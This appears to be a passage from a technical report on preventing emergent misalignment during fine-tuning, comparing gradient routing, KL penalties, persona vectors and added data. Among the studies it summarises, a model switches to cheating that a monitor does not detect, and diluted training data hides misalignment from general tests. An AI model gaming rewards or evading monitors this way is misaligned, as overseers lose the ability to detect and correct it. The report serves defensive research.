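where *z*ₖ is the strength of feature *k* in the new model and *z*ₖ⁰ its strength in the original. The penalty is zero unless a harmful feature grows. For features that weaken as a model becomes misaligned, the penalty works the other way round.

The features came from a model trained on bad financial advice, but blocking them reduced misalignment by an average of 93% across six other kinds of fine-tuning data. The models still learned the narrow tasks, with only about a 4% drop in performance. But misalignment gradually returned over several passes through the data. Further tests suggested that other features in the same layer had come to play a similar role, so a penalty on 20 features evidently doesn't cover everything that can produce bad behavior.

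### Choosing where a concept will be learned

All these methods look for a concept after the model has learned it. Gradient routing lets the developer choose its location beforehand. In its simplest form, the update for each weight becomes

*w* ← *w* − *η* *m*(*x*) *g*

where *m*(*x*) is 1 if the weight may learn from example *x* and 0 if it may not.

In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) tried a version of this on a language model with 303 million weights, trained from scratch. Whenever the next token was "California", the training code let gradients through only one entry of the activations in the middle layers. After training, that entry was linked to California and also to Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although the rule mentioned only California. Increasing the entry's value made the model write about California.

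This partly addresses the problem that nobody knows in advance which neuron will represent a concept, because the developer chose the neuron with a rule about one word. But the model still learned everything it knew about California from the text, and no single word marks all examples of honesty.

For broader subjects, developers need labels. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserved some weights for biology while training a 254-million-weight model on Wikipedia. Articles labeled as biology updated only the reserved weights. For some of the other articles, the program set the reserved weights to zero so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. Deleting the reserved weights after training removed much of the model's knowledge of biology. This method gave a better balance between losing biology and keeping other knowledge than filtering out the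 biology articles did, but it used about 6% more computing. In a related test with two languages, unlabeled examples of the unwanted language still mostly updated the reserved weights, so the labels didn't have to be complete.

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), Ward, Hu and colleagues applied the idea to cheating. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on arithmetic puzzles that it could cheat at in three ways, only one of which a simple monitor detected. When they lowered the reward for detected cheating, the model switched to an undetected kind in about 26% of its attempts. When they instead routed the detected cases into removable weights and then deleted those weights, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero, and the model still got better at the puzzles.

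This is closer to shaping a disposition, because the method removed forms of cheating that nobody had labeled. It doesn't always work this well, because useful skills can also end up in the removable weights and be removed with them, and what those weights learn from detected cheating may not cover the undetected kinds.

### Changing the method or changing the data

Kaczér and colleagues compared several of these methods with simply adding good examples to the training data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion weights on four datasets of about 6,000 examples each. One dataset contained insecure code, and the others contained bad legal, medical and security advice. GPT-4o-mini then graded the models' answers.

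The team took the good examples from a general collection of instructions and answers, in an amount equal to 5% of the fine-tuning data. In one version they chose them at random. In another they scored each example by

(*L*ₘ − *L*ₐ) / *L*ₐ

where *L*ₐ is an aligned model's loss on the answer and *L*ₘ is the average loss of several deliberately misaligned models. If these are 1.2 and 1.8, the score is 0.5. A high score means that the answer is much less likely to come from a misaligned model, so training on it should discourage misalignment. Refusals often scored highly but made the fine-tuned models less coherent, so the team filtered them out.

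The table shows average rates of misaligned answers over the four datasets.

| Method | General questions, 7B | General questions, 32B | Questions in the trained subject, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 18.8% | 30.3% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 2.8% | 19.2% |
| Feature distance (LDIFS) | 18.8% | Not reported | 36.0% |
| Persona vector | 0.8% | 0.6% | 22.8% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 4.5% | 34.6% |
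| Random good examples | 2.2% | 5.2% | 35.5% |
| Selected good examples | 1.0% | 4.5% | 36.3% |

In the study, a high number in the last column counts as a success, because a good method should stop bad behavior from spreading while still letting the model learn the narrow task. By that standard, the selected examples did best on the smaller model. The persona vector was slightly better at preventing general misalignment, and models trained with it wrote fewer incoherent answers (4% against 13%), but it often prevented them from learning the narrow task too. On the larger model, adding 5% data was less effective, but raising the amount to 50% reduced general misalignment to about 0.3%.

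The team also checked whether the methods interfered with harmless learning. In one task, the model had to simplify arithmetic expressions in which symbols such as + and × had swapped meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the altered expressions, but with the KL penalty accuracy was only 0% to 1%. None of the other methods lowered accuracy much. On questions in Faroese, a language the model handled poorly, the KL penalty didn't cause a similar drop, and the persona vector raised accuracy from about 41% to 49%, an improvement the team couldn't fully explain.

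The persona vector had its worst result in reinforcement learning. A model with 3 billion weights started at 66% accuracy on school math problems, and ordinary training raised this to 91%. With the evil vector at full strength, accuracy fell to 38%, perhaps because the vector spoiled the model's own answers and left few good ones to reward. Accuracy reached 88% with the KL penalty, 91% with the inoculation prompt, and between 91% and 94% with random good examples. Trait vectors may still be useful in reinforcement learning if they are applied differently. *VSPO* (2026) uses them to vary a model's responses during training, so that the updates can shape its behavior.

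All the methods needed little extra compute. The KL penalty needs an extra pass through the original model, and the persona vector took less than an hour on one GPU. Adding 5% more data requires about 5% more training. The team estimates that scoring 10,000 candidate examples takes 0.7 GPU-hours, while a hundred fine-tuning runs, which could all use those scores, take 80.

These results favor changing the data, but not decisively. Each figure in the main comparison comes from a single training run or the average of four single runs. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that their feature penalty gave a better balance than KL penalties, persona vectors or inoculation prompts, but they didn't compare it with added data. A more serious concern is that a low misalignment rate on general questions may overstate how well either method works. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes work by Dubiński and colleagues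 in which diluting bad data with other examples hid misalignment from general tests, but the models still misbehaved on prompts that resembled their training. Inoculation prompts had the same problem.

### Side effects and larger models

A direction that changes one trait may change others too. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned models to make things up while steering with a hallucination vector. In Qwen2.5-7B, the strongest steering only lowered the hallucination score to 77%, but it cut the success rate of harmful requests from 72% to 4%. The fine-tuning data had probably weakened the model's refusals, and the vector may have counteracted this. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering with a sycophancy vector raised the success rate on the same test from 8% to 12%. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed in either case,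 so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed both effects.

There is less evidence from larger models. Ward's team trained a model with 32 billion weights on programming examples. Half of the examples involved cheating, and only a fifth of those were labeled. After routing and deletion, the model never cheated in 99 test tasks, even when a prompt told it to, whereas the model before this training cheated in about 30% of them. This was a single run, and most methods did about equally well when no prompt told the model to cheat.

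In Llama-3.3-70B, directions for a trait seem to still work after harmful fine-tuning. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) took an honesty direction from the original model and applied it after training on risky financial advice had made the model misaligned. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 41% to between 21% and 24%. This steering happened while the model was answering, so the result doesn't show that training with the direction would have prevented the misalignment.

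An ordinary setting, the number of training steps, may also help. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) examined models as large as DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B as they learned to write insecure code. In the runs that became broadly misaligned, an average of 93% of the task learning happened before the misalignment appeared, so stopping early would have kept most of the skill. But the last safe step ranged from 8 to 36 out of 40, even though the task was the same, so a developer would have to test each model during training to know when to stop.

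### Is this still control through code?

Each method needs something that a programmer couldn't write from scratch.

| Method | What it needs besides code |
|---|---|
| KL penalty or feature distance | A trusted model |
| Persona vector or concept ablation | A trained model and contrasting prompts |
| Feature penalty | A sparse autoencoder, a misaligned model and test prompts |
| Gradient routing | Labels for some examples, or a rule that finds them |
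| Selected good examples | A dataset, an aligned model and several misaligned ones |

This report counts pretrained weights and anything extracted from them as data, so none of the methods that start from a trained model control its properties through code alone.

Pretraining changes what a developer can specify, because once a model has learned a concept, the developer can select it with a few words. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a program can extract a persona vector automatically from just a description of the trait in ordinary language. Nobody could write the thousands of numbers in such a vector by hand, or list every situation in which a person might act maliciously.

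One experiment by Grant's team shows how large an effect this selection can have. They fine-tuned a model on normal answers, which left its evil score at zero. Then they repeated the training on the same answers, but added a short piece of code and a vector so that the gradient always pushed activations toward evil. The score rose to 97.7, although this also made models much less coherent. No example in the fine-tuning data expressed evil, so everything the model knew about it came from earlier training.

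A developer who starts with a pretrained model can therefore change the fine-tuning program to target a trait that the fine-tuning data don't contain. The model must already represent the trait, and the developer must be able to find that representation. "Evil" is an easy case because it affects so many kinds of answer. None of these experiments tried to instill something as specific as loyalty to one company, or tested whether a value chosen this way would hold up during long tasks.
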